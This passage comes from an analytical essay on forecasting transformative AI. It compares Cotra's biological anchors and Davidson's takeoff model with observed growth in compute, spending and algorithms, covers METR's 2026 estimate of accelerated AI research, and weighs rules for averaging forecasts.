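Correcting only the starting cost, from $35 million to $50 million, brings the worked example's median forward by less than two years. The error matters more as evidence against the 8.4-year doubling time, which the forecasters reached by expecting recent growth to nearly stop. Epoch AI has since estimated that training costs grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, doubling in less than ten months. At that pace, costs would rise from $50 million in 2022 to Cotra's ceiling by about 2032. The forecasters were therefore right that the trend could not last until 2050, but they expected it to end much too early.

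The superforecasters' other forecasts about AI erred in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by September 2025. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts in the field. Across all subjects, individual forecasters did worse than a rule that extended the current trend, and the groups' medians did not beat it. These results are a reason to prefer the observed trend to the forecasters' judgment over two or three years, but they provide little evidence about spending in the 2040s.

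### Growth rates as single values

Each run of the spreadsheet uses a single value for each growth rate, whether the inputs are Cotra's or the forecasters', so Hobbhahn considers its distribution of dates too narrow. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* argues that the halving times for hardware prices and compute requirements should be distributions that can change over time. Hobbhahn's change of view on hardware shows how uncertain those halving times are. In 2022, Hobbhahn expected price improvements to slow down, but withdrew the argument in 2023 because it had relied on a number format that AI developers no longer favored. Chips had improved faster in the lower-precision formats that developers were using.

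We can use Hadshar's three runs to estimate roughly how much this matters. If we give 60% weight to the median inputs and 20% each to the aggressive and conservative ones, the mixture gives about 3% by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 57% by 2100. Only the 2100 figure differs noticeably from the median run, which gave 61%.

Uncertainty about the growth of effective compute has little effect at first because the compute requirement is already so uncertain. Across the six anchors in the worked example, the requirement has a standard deviation of about 4.3 orders of magnitude. If annual growth has a standard deviation of 0.1 orders of magnitude, roughly the gap between Cotra's initial rate and the forecasters', then total growth has a standard deviation of one order after ten years and three after thirty. If the growth rate and the requirement are independent, their variances add, so the combined standard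 deviation is 4.4 orders after ten years and 5.3 after thirty.

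## How the assumed growth and spending compare with 2020 to 2026

Six years of data now exist for the growth rates that Cotra and the superforecasters had to guess. In 2025, John Crox made a detailed comparison using a successor to Cotra's model, one in which AI speeds up its own development.

### A model in which AI does some of the research

Tom Davidson published the successor to Cotra's model in 2023 and summarized it in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. The full report, for Open Philanthropy, defines the effective compute of the largest training run as software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent, the same three factors Cotra used. In Davidson's model, these factors grow faster as AI improves, instead of following fixed paths as they do in Cotra's.

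Davidson assumes that an AI trained with more effective compute can automate a larger share of economic tasks, with each task weighted by what people earned for doing it in 2020. By his central estimate, going from 1% of tasks to 20% takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another four. Training an AI that can automate every task takes 1e36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. He counts an AI as able to automate a task if organizations could profitably adapt their work to use it within a year.

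AI that automates research tasks adds to research effort. In the model, each doubling of that effort raises software efficiency by 1.25 doublings, so if effort grows 2.4-fold in a year, efficiency grows about threefold. The model also has a feedback loop through investment. Once AI can do about 6% of all economic tasks and 20% of those in AI research, investors notice its potential and spend much more on chips.

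The original model starts with effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the four orders of magnitude between 20% and 100% automation would take about ten years. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) reports that Davidson estimates about three. The seven-year difference could account for most of the gap between Cotra's median of 2053 and Davidson's of 2043, as Alexander gives them.

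### Assumed and observed growth

Crox's review, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, replaces Davidson's growth rates with measurements by Epoch AI. Compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, and algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, so effective compute grew about twelvefold a year.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* retells the review with somewhat different numbers. It puts observed growth at 10.7-fold a year, from 3.6-fold growth in computation and threefold growth in efficiency. This is close to Crox's twelvefold, since seven orders of magnitude take 6.8 years at 10.7-fold growth and 6.5 at twelvefold. But Alexander also uses 3.6 for the total growth that Cotra and Davidson expected, which conflicts with Crox's 2.5. Davidson's inputs support Crox's figure. World output grows 3% a year, the share of it spent on chips grows 19%, and the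 share of chips used for training grows 55%, which multiply to 1.9. Software growth of about 1.3-fold brings the total to 2.5. Seven orders of magnitude would take 13 years at 3.6-fold growth, but 18 at 2.5-fold.

Cotra expected spending to grow much faster before 2025 than after it, so no single figure describes her forecast. The table shows her assumptions as yearly multiples beside Epoch AI's measurements, as Crox and Alexander report them.

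| Yearly growth | Cotra, 2020 to 2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 2.6 to 3.5 | 1.4 | 2.4 to 2.6 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Computation in the largest run | 3.5 to 4.6 | 1.9 | 3.6 to 5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.4 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 4 to 6.5 | 2.3 to 2.6 | 11 to 12 |

Cotra's forecast of computation was about right up to 2025. She expected spending to grow slightly faster than it did and chips to improve slightly more slowly than they did. Almost all of her error for those years came from her forecast of algorithmic progress.

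Her forecast also depends on spending growth slowing sharply after 2025, from doubling every seven to nine months to doubling every two years. That slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that spending on computation was tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic. These figures cover all of each company's computing, so they are only indirect evidence about its largest training run.

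### Why faster growth alone doesn't give 2030

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox enters Epoch AI's numbers. In Crox's review, however, the faster growth moves the online model's original date of 2040 only to late 2034. Crox also lowers the compute requirement from 1e36 FLOP to 2e32 FLOP.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
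| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox then builds scenarios outside the online model, in which growth gradually slows. They range from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030.

A calculation shows why the second change is necessary. Crox estimates that the leading systems of 2024 had about 1e27 FLOP of effective compute on a 2022 base. At twelvefold annual growth, effective compute would take a little over eight years to rise nine orders of magnitude to 1e36, reaching it in 2033. It would take just under five years to rise 5.3 orders to 2e32, reaching it in late 2029.

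To get the lower requirement, Crox estimated that the 2024 systems could already automate 2.5% of AI research, within a range of 1% to 10%. He based this partly on research engineering tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. On those tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview scored about as well as human researchers who had four hours, but people gained far more from additional time. Crox then applied Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude.

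Crox calls the change in growth rates uncontroversial and the change in the requirement more debatable. If the 2024 systems could automate only 1% of research tasks and the full range took eight orders of magnitude instead of six, the requirement would be 1e35 FLOP. At twelvefold growth, that would add two and a half years to the date. In Crox's conservative scenario, where growth also slows sharply, full automation arrives around 2035 or 2036.

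So about half of the move from 2040 to 2028 comes from measured growth and half from a judgment about what existing systems could do. As with Cotra's 2022 revision, the exact split depends on the order in which the changes are made. Faster growth brings the forecast forward by five or six years if Crox makes that change first, but by only three or four if he lowers the requirement first.

### How Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress

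Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who took six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and retrained each until it matched AlexNet. They found that the training compute needed halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew 1.7-fold a year. The only other broad survey she knew of dated from 2013, before most of the deep learning boom.

She then lowered the estimate to between 1.2- and 1.4-fold a year for a transformative model. She expected many readers to want a different adjustment, and some to want the estimate raised instead.

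On a logarithmic scale, the adjustment accounts for only about a third of the gap between her rate and Epoch AI's. The rest comes from the study itself, since even 1.7-fold growth is far below threefold. Alexander attributes this to the choice of task. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. By the end of the study period, matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had already found most of the large efficiency gains. Developers of leading models were working on harder problems, where more gains remained.

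The threefold figure is uncertain. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds gains of only about 1.6-fold a year when the size of the model and its training data stay fixed, close to the rate for image classifiers. That measure leaves out better data and any improvement that helps only larger models, so it probably understates what developers gained in practice.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* tries to account for the gains one by one. It attributes a factor of perhaps 3 to mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each input, and less than 1.5 to five smaller refinements combined. It adds a guess of another factor of 2 for techniques that earlier work had not covered. Together these multiply to about 9, equal to two years of threefold annual growth. If the threefold figure is right, other innovations, such as methods for handling longer texts,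 must have contributed a great deal.

Crox mentions errors in both directions. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, beats older designs at large scale but does worse at small scale, so comparisons on small models can miss its benefit. But developers often tune settings for one family of models, and those gains may not carry over to the next.

### How much of the error one rate explains

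Alexander concludes that Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was the main reason her forecast was late, and that correcting it alone would have brought the forecast very close to current views. With Davidson's growth rates, algorithmic progress is only narrowly the main cause. Raising it from 1.3-fold to threefold a year accounts for a little under 60% of the logarithmic gap between 2.5-fold and 10.7-fold growth, and faster growth in computation accounts for the rest. If the true rate of algorithmic progress is 1.6-fold a year, the gap is smaller and algorithmic progress accounts for only about a quarter of it.

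Cotra's model also limits the total improvement in algorithms. We can test both assumptions in the worked example with spread-out anchors, keeping her spending, hardware prices and weights unchanged.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency since 2020 | Median with Cotra's limits | Median without limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 2049 | 2047 |
| 1.6-fold | 2048 | 2040 |
| 3-fold | 2048 | 2033 |

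Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone brings the median forward by only about a year, because the faster progress soon reaches the limits Cotra set on total improvement. Removing the limits alone brings it forward by two years, and doing both brings it forward by 16. Alexander's conclusion is therefore right only if correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress includes removing the limits.

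Some evidence supports dropping them. Cotra allowed a 100-fold efficiency improvement for the short-horizon anchor over the whole century. Starting from 2020, efficiency would have passed that limit in early 2024 if it tripled each year, or would reach it around 2030 if it grew 1.6-fold each year. This comparison assumes that efficiency gains in today's models would carry over to a transformative one.

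Without the limits, raising the growth in computation after 2025 to the observed 3.6-fold a year moves the median from 2033 to 2031, with Cotra's anchors and weights unchanged. Davidson's model reaches a similar date only if its requirement is lowered, because it starts from 1e36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, whereas the median of Cotra's distribution is about 1e35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

The blogger nostalgebraist had warned that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two inputs. He mainly objected to its reliance on Moore's law, the long trend toward cheaper computing. If hardware keeps improving for long enough, the model eventually predicts enough computation for almost any approach, even simulating evolution. By his reading of Cotra's results, the probability of TAI by 2100 was 78% with her full hardware forecast but only 34% if computers never improved. He added in passing that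 the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong parts of the model.

Alexander replies that continued hardware progress is one of many background assumptions, like no meteor hitting the Earth, and that the model is still useful once we accept it. He also thinks AGI will probably arrive before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption will not matter much. But he agrees with the broader warning, and says that algorithmic progress turned out to be "where all the action was".

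The reply works for early dates, because at Cotra's rate cheaper hardware adds only 1.2 orders of magnitude in a decade, much less than the other trends have added since 2020. The reply works less well for the late tail, or for a forecast with slow spending growth, such as the superforecasters'. Hardware became less important because spending grew and algorithms improved so quickly, which nobody could take for granted in 2020.

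### Training costs and the 1% ceiling

Crox cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, cost about $400 million to train. Cotra had projected $1 billion for the largest run of that year. Costs have been growing 2.4-fold a year, so her figure was about one year's growth too high. Her ceiling on spending is 1% of American GDP, which is about $30 trillion, so the ceiling is $300 billion, or 750 times the cost of GPT-4.5. If costs keep growing at the same rate, they will reach it in 2032 or 2033. If they instead doubled every two years from Cotra's $1 billion, they would reach it in the early 2040s.

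OpenAI spent $7 billion on computation in 2024, according to Crox, about 17 times the cost of training GPT-4.5. Cotra assumed that a whole project would cost only five times as much as its final training run. The two ratios cover different things, because OpenAI's total includes serving customers and developing other models. But if a project did cost 17 times as much as its final run, Cotra's limit of 5% of GDP for the project would leave only 0.3% for the run, or about $90 billion. If costs grew 2.4-fold a year, they would reach that lower limit a little more than a year sooner.

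Company budgets have grown since then. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. If Anthropic's largest training run took the same share of that annual budget as GPT-4.5 took of OpenAI's, it would cost about $2.3 billion. This is a rough guess, and it is still only 1/130 of the ceiling.

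Capital spending is much larger than spending on a single training run. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion that year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total of up to $740 billion is about 2.5% of American GDP. It pays for buildings, chips and other equipment that will serve many customers for years, and not all of it is for AI. A single training run uses a small part of that equipment for a few months.

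Companies' spending plans show that they can raise money on the scale Cotra had in mind. Amazon's planned spending alone is nearly as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan and Apollo projects used in a year. But the plans don't show that any company would spend that much on one training run, since it would need to expect enough revenue from the run to cover the cost.

### Power, chips and finance

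A developer could run short of other resources before it reaches the spending ceiling. Crox expects electricity to become a serious constraint at about 1e29 FLOP, chip production and data at about 1e30, and the speed of communication within data centers at about 1e31. GPT-4 used about 3e25 FLOP in 2022. If computation grows 3.6-fold a year from there, the largest training run would reach these three levels in about 2029, 2031 and 2032. Developers can ease the electricity constraint by spreading a run across several sites with separate power supplies.

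Recent construction has nearly kept pace. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips only by using a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. If their use grew 3.6-fold a year while the supply grew 2.5-fold, they would need the entire supply by about 2029. Before then, a company could devote more of its own chips to its largest run, but that would leave fewer for experiments and customers. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for using models appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to run them.

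Limited funding could also slow growth at about the same time. Crox estimates that continuing the trend past 2030 would require about $600 billion of data centers for training and serving the leading models, and doubts that investors would pay for them unless AGI looked very close. In his central scenario, growth in computation therefore falls from fourfold a year to 2.5-fold by the early 2030s. He also assumes slower algorithmic progress, falling from threefold to 2.25-fold, in case the number of skilled researchers grows more slowly.

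A slowdown in spending matters more if algorithmic progress slows too. In the worked example with observed growth and no limits on algorithms, the evolution anchor's median requirement becomes affordable in about 2037. That date moves to 2040 if spending stops growing faster than GDP in 2032, and to about 2050 if algorithmic progress also falls to Cotra's original rate that year. The combined median is 2031 in all three cases.

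### Faster progress in 2026

Growth in AI capabilities has sped up on several measures, though the comparison so far treats growth since 2020 as steady. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* (2026) finds clear acceleration in three of four measures, around the time in 2024 when developers introduced reasoning models, which do more computation before they answer. Most of the evidence comes from programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. *METR Time Horizons* finds that the length of software tasks AI can complete had begun doubling every 3.5 months, compared with every seven months over the longer record.

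In a November 2026 assessment of progress inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, a period that already includes the first reasoning models. METR's plausible range, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

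METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. It attributed most of the speedup in October 2026 to Anthropic's use of AI in research, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The investigation took about 11 weeks and drew on internal data and about 15 staff interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that employees using the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI. If they are right, most of that gain has not led to faster progress on the benchmarks.

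The estimate covers only one company, and outsiders can't check much of the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

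We can translate METR's estimate into effective compute if we assume that benchmark scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. Growth of 10.7-fold a year is 1.03 orders of magnitude, with 0.56 from computation and 0.48 from algorithms. To double the total without faster growth in computation, algorithms would have to contribute 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about 32-fold growth a year instead of threefold. At the low end of METR's range, they would have to contribute sixfold growth. Algorithms may be improving that quickly, or training compute may no longer explain capability very well.

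If the growth of effective compute doubled at the start of 2026 and stayed at the new rate, the worked example's median would move from 2031 to 2028. METR's full range gives dates from 2027 to 2029. With growth this fast, the anchors' weights hardly affect the median.

This is the feedback that Davidson's model describes, but it seems to have started earlier than Crox expected. In his central scenario, AI barely changes the overall pace in 2026 and 2027, and rapid acceleration begins in 2028, when AI automates more than 80% of AI research. METR found a doubling in 2026, while AI was still mainly assisting human researchers. It saw no significant bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and was not confident in its final assessment.

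## Weighting whole models and the choice of averaging rule

So far, the weights have applied to anchors within a single model. A forecaster who doubts the whole model can give it only part of the weight and spread the rest over models based on different reasoning. Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023) combined five models this way for Epoch AI in *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines*.

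### Epoch AI's weights

Eight members of Epoch AI's staff judged how likely each model's assumptions and methods were to be essentially accurate. The review scaled each person's answers to add up to 100% and averaged them:

- Cotra's biological anchors got an average weight of 0.50.
- Davidson's semi-informative priors, which treat AI research as a series of trials that have all failed so far, got 0.28.
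- A "phase transitions" model got 0.16. It looks at how many times the economy doubled in size between past shifts to much more productive ways of working, and estimates when the next shift is due.
- An insights-based model got 0.03. It counts major discoveries in AI since 1945, extends the count in a straight line, and estimates when the total will reach the number that AI requires.
- A model of whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain, also got 0.03. It estimates when hardware, funding, brain scanning and neuroscience will all be good enough.

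Biological anchors is the only model based mainly on compute. The emulation model uses computation for one of its four ingredients, so compute-based reasoning has about half the total weight.

| Model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 |
| Phase transitions | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 |
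| Insights-based | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
| Epoch AI's weighted average | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 |

The weighted average has a median 37 years later than the median from biological anchors alone, because nearly half the weight is on models that give AI at most a 21% chance of arriving this century.

The staff disagreed a good deal. Some preferred the "inside view", which extends trends in the drivers of AI progress, and others gave as much weight to the "outside view", which relies on broad historical base rates. To see how much this matters, we can multiply each person's weights by the probabilities above and add the results. For Respondent 2, the sum for 2050 is 0.42 × 47% + 0.50 × 11% + 0.02 × 8% + 0.02 × 25% + 0.04 × 8%, or about 26%.

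| Whose weights | Biological anchors | Semi-informative priors | AI by 2050 | AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 5 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 16% | 33% |
| Respondent 2 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 26% | 46% |
| Staff average | 0.50 | 0.28 | 29% | 51% |
| Respondent 3 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 41% | 69% |

Respondent 3's weights add up to 0.99 because of rounding, so the table scales them to 1. Without scaling, the 2050 figure is 40.5%. Respondent 3's weights put the median in the 2060s, while those of Respondents 2 and 5 put it after 2100, a difference of more than three decades between colleagues at one organization who weighted the same five models.

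The sums for the staff average don't quite match the published 27% and 54%. Epoch AI first fitted a gamma curve to each model's known probabilities and then averaged the curves. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through three given points. For instance, the simplest kind of gamma curve, if it starts in 2023 and passes through 47% in 2050, gives 15% in 2030, not the 8% from biological anchors. Misfits like this probably explain why the published average for 2030 is 8%, when averaging the five listed probabilities directly gives about 6%.

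The fitted curves also eventually reach 100%, so they assign no probability to "never". This is why the combined forecast has a date for 90% probability, the year 3022.

### Three ways to average

Epoch AI averaged the models' probabilities for each year, which is the mixture formula from earlier. Another rule uses odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The geometric mean of odds raises each model's odds to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

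F(t) / (1 − F(t)) = [F₁(t) / (1 − F₁(t))]^w₁ × [F₂(t) / (1 − F₂(t))]^w₂ × …

A forecaster can also average dates. If Tᵢ(p) is the year in which model i reaches probability p, the combined forecast reaches p in the year

T(p) = w₁ × T₁(p) + w₂ × T₂(p) + …

For 2050, the biological anchors model's probability of 47% corresponds to odds of 0.89, and the other models' odds are 0.12, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.33. With the staff's average weights, the geometric mean of the odds is 0.32, or a probability of 24%, compared with 29% from averaging the probabilities. The geometric mean gives a lower figure here because it is more sensitive to how far below 50% the pessimistic models are.

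Averaging dates makes the combined forecast reach low probabilities later. The five models reach 10% probability between 2031 and 2060, and the weighted average of those years is 2038, compared with 2032 in the published forecast. The average median is harder to determine because three of the models have medians after 2100 or 3000. Each century added to the median of the semi-informative priors model would add 28 years to the average. If one model gives a 22% chance that AI never arrives, it never reaches 80% probability, so there is no average date for 80%.

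The weights affect the combined probability for 2050 more than the averaging rule does, although Epoch AI concluded that the combined forecast is more sensitive to the rule. The respondents' weights move the 2050 probability by 25 points, while averaging odds instead of probabilities changes it by five. By 2100, both rules give 51%.

The conclusion makes more sense for medians and late tails. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two models that each assume a constant yearly chance of AI, a fast one with a median 30 years away and a slow one with a median 300 years away.

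| | Years until 10% | Years until 50% | Years until 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model | 5 | 30 | 100 |
| Slow model | 46 | 300 | 997 |
| Average of probabilities | 9 | 78 | 697 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 14 | 78 | 211 |
| Average of dates | 25 | 165 | 548 |

Averaging odds instead of probabilities leaves the median unchanged but makes the 90% date almost five centuries earlier. Averaging dates more than doubles the median. Under probability averaging, moving ten percentage points of weight from the slow model to the fast one lowers the median from 78 years to 60 and the 90% date from 697 years to 600. So when models disagree by centuries, as Epoch AI's do, the averaging rule can matter more than a moderate change in weights.

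The choice of averaging rule matters much less when forecasters roughly agree. The review also combined five judgment-based forecasts, including those from a survey of AI researchers, the forecasting site Metaculus and the forecasting team Samotsvety. Their probabilities for 2050 ranged from 40% to 63%, and both rules give a combined 57%.

### Rival hypotheses and informed opinions

Epoch AI averaged probabilities for the models and used the geometric mean of odds for the human forecasts. Each model starts from different assumptions, and its weight is the probability that those assumptions are true. The result is a mixture like Cotra's, which is appropriate if exactly one set of assumptions holds. The human forecasters had already weighed several models and arguments, so the aim is to pool what they know rather than treat their forecasts as alternatives of which one must be right.

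When a forecaster combines rival hypotheses with the geometric mean of odds, one very low probability can sharply lower the combined forecast, as Cotra's anchors show. In the worked example with spread-out anchors, scaling the six anchors' weights to sum to 100% and averaging their probabilities gives a 10% chance of TAI by 2030. The geometric mean of odds gives 2.5%, mainly because the evolution anchor's own probability by 2030 is about 1 in 25,000. "None of these" gives TAI no chance this century, so including it with even a tiny weight would multiply the odds by zero and make the combined forecast zero in every year until 2100.

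Statisticians have argued for decades about which rule to use for combining informed opinions. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews the early work, and a later survey, *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014), explains which conditions lead to which rule. If there are more than two possible outcomes, only a weighted average of probabilities meets two conditions: the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event, and the group adopts any opinion its members all share. Dietrich and List think this makes the weighted average a fair compromise, but not a good way to combine evidence.

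They prefer the geometric rule when everyone has the same information and interprets it differently. Its main attraction is external Bayesianity, which means that if new evidence arrives and everyone agrees on its strength, the group gets the same answer whether members update before or after combining their opinions. Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (1984) that, under certain technical conditions, only the geometric rule has this property. For a yes-or-no question, the rule is the same as the geometric mean of odds. For a whole distribution of dates, it multiplies the probability densities, which in the example above puts the median 55 years away and the 90% date 181 years away.

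External Bayesianity is less attractive for rival models. When a year passes without TAI, a model that gave TAI a high probability that year should lose weight, as in the Bayesian update of Cotra's anchors, but the geometric rule keeps the weights fixed. Critics of the rule made the same objection about experts, arguing that the group should put more trust in an expert who anticipated the new evidence better than the others.

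### What averaging does to calibration

The case against averaging probabilities is that it can lose calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, showed that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated except in trivial cases.

An example in *Average probabilities, not log odds* helps explain why. Two experts start at 50%, find independent evidence against a claim, and each end up at 25%. Each piece of evidence favors "no" by three to one, so together they favor it by nine to one, which makes the right answer 10%. Averaging the experts' probabilities or taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 25%. If the experts had started at 10% and each moved up to 25%, the right answer would be 50%. When people's information is private in this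 way, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities, with an adjustment for shared background knowledge.

AI forecasters mostly rely on shared information. They read the same reports and each other's forecasts. Cotra's personal forecast, one of the five that Epoch AI combined, drew on her own model. Multiplying the forecasters' probabilities would therefore count the same evidence several times.

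Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that averaging calibrated forecast distributions gives a distribution that is too wide. Real forecasts are often too narrow, and in those cases the extra width helps, which may be why averaging works well in practice. If Hobbhahn is right that Cotra's model is overconfident, its forecast is also too narrow.

Gneiting and Ranjan also studied a correction that passes the average through another curve, the beta distribution, to widen or narrow it. As *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) explains, the forecaster has to estimate the curve's two parameters and the weights from past data. Weather forecasters have plenty of it, but nobody has a record of correct and incorrect forecast dates for TAI from which to make these estimates.

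None of this counts against averaging rival hypotheses. The theorems assume that each forecast is calibrated on its own information, but at most one of Cotra's anchors is right.

Averaging dates gives the same mean as averaging probabilities but always a narrower distribution, according to *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*. In the example with the fast and slow models, both rules give a mean of 238 years. The narrower forecast can be better if the individual forecasts are too wide, but expert judgments often aren't. *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) tested averaging dates on 49 studies, and in 28 of them the combined forecasts fit the outcomes so badly that chance was an unlikely explanation.

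### The dispute over odds

Jaime Sevilla, who co-wrote Epoch AI's review, argued in 2021 that forecasters should use the geometric mean of odds by default. *Aggregating forecasts* gives a theoretical argument for this, from external Bayesianity, and an empirical one, from forecasting contests. In the main study, 1,300 people forecast 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the average probability and the median.

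A check on about 850 resolved Metaculus questions also favored the geometric mean of odds. With more weight on recent forecasts, its average error on a logarithmic scale was 0.370, compared with 0.392 for the average probability. Without that weighting, the errors were 0.409 and 0.438. Weighting recent forecasts more heavily therefore reduced the error more than changing the averaging rule did, whereas Epoch AI found that the rule mattered more than the weights for its models. Metaculus users answer the same yes-or-no question, often with much of the same information, so their forecasts rarely differ as widely as those of biological anchors and the insights-based model.

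*Average probabilities, not log odds* replies that the odds rule gives inconsistent answers. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of odds gives each event about 32.5%, so the total is about 97% instead of 100%. Scaling the results up to 100% fixes the total, but then an event's probability depends on whether anyone asked about the other two.

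This problem also affects timelines. If biological anchors and semi-informative priors get equal weight, the combined probability that AI arrives between 2030 and 2050 depends on how their odds are combined. Combining their odds of arrival by 2030 and by 2050, then subtracting the resulting probabilities, gives 18%. Combining their odds for the period itself gives 15%. Averaging probabilities instead of combining odds gives 22% with both methods.

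Each side also has examples in which the other rule does badly. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth person puts it at 1 in 10, the average probability is about 1 in 100, which makes a worthless ticket look attractive. The odds rule gives roughly 1 in 20 million. But under the odds rule, one careless forecaster who gives a probability very close to zero can lower the combined forecast almost without limit.

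A commenter simulated experts who watch the same situation develop but stop at different times. The odds rule did better because it gives more influence to extreme forecasts, which tended to come from the experts who had watched longest and so knew the most. AI forecasters may also share most of their information, but an extreme date for TAI is only weak evidence that the forecaster knows more.

Theorists haven't settled the question either. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) found that when people share a prior, the geometric rule can match the answer of a Bayesian who treats everyone's opinions as evidence, while a weighted average of probabilities can do so only in trivial cases. *Combining Evidence* (Evans and Guo, 2022) favors the weighted average because it preserves agreement about what the evidence supports.

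Sevilla later made an exception for models with mutually exclusive assumptions and recommended averaging their probabilities. There is good reason to follow that advice for Cotra's anchors. The contest results favor the odds rule for considered opinions based on overlapping information, though the contest questions resolved within a few years.

### Models that don't exclude each other

Epoch AI's five models are further from being mutually exclusive than Cotra's anchors are. Davidson's semi-informative priors model and the biological anchors model could both be reasonable, since Davidson deliberately left out most of what we know about how AI works. Someone who accepts both might start from Davidson's forecast and update it on the evidence about computation. Averaging the two instead treats the less informed forecast as a rival hypothesis, and the late median of 2089 depends heavily on that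 choice.

Whole brain emulation could lead to advanced AI whether or not machine learning does. Giving the emulation model 3% of the weight leaves the combined probability by 2050 at 29%, the same as dropping it and scaling up the other weights. If we instead accept the model's 25% and treat emulation as an independent route, the chance that at least one route succeeds by 2050 is 1 − 0.71 × 0.75, or 47%. That is probably too high, because progress in the two fields is linked and Epoch AI's staff doubted the emulation model. It would be better to express that doubt by lowering the model's own probability before combining the routes than by giving the model a low weight.

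### Models that define the target differently

Epoch AI warned that the models and forecasters differed in what they were predicting. Cotra estimated when the computation for TAI would be affordable, and the emulation model estimates when a brain simulation will be feasible. The phase transitions model predicts a new era of economic growth, which need not come from AI. Samotsvety's forecasters predicted a system that could pass a demanding Turing test against a person in the top 5% who can consult experts.

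Changing how a milestone is defined can move its forecast date further than any plausible change in weights. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2023, fitted a gamma curve to each of 1,714 responses, and averaged the curves. This gave a 50% chance by 2047 of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. For the automation of every occupation, the date was 2116, 69 years later, even though the two milestones sound almost equivalent. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* merges the two questions into a single estimate and takes the median of the individual curves, though its author was quite uncertain which averaging rule is best.

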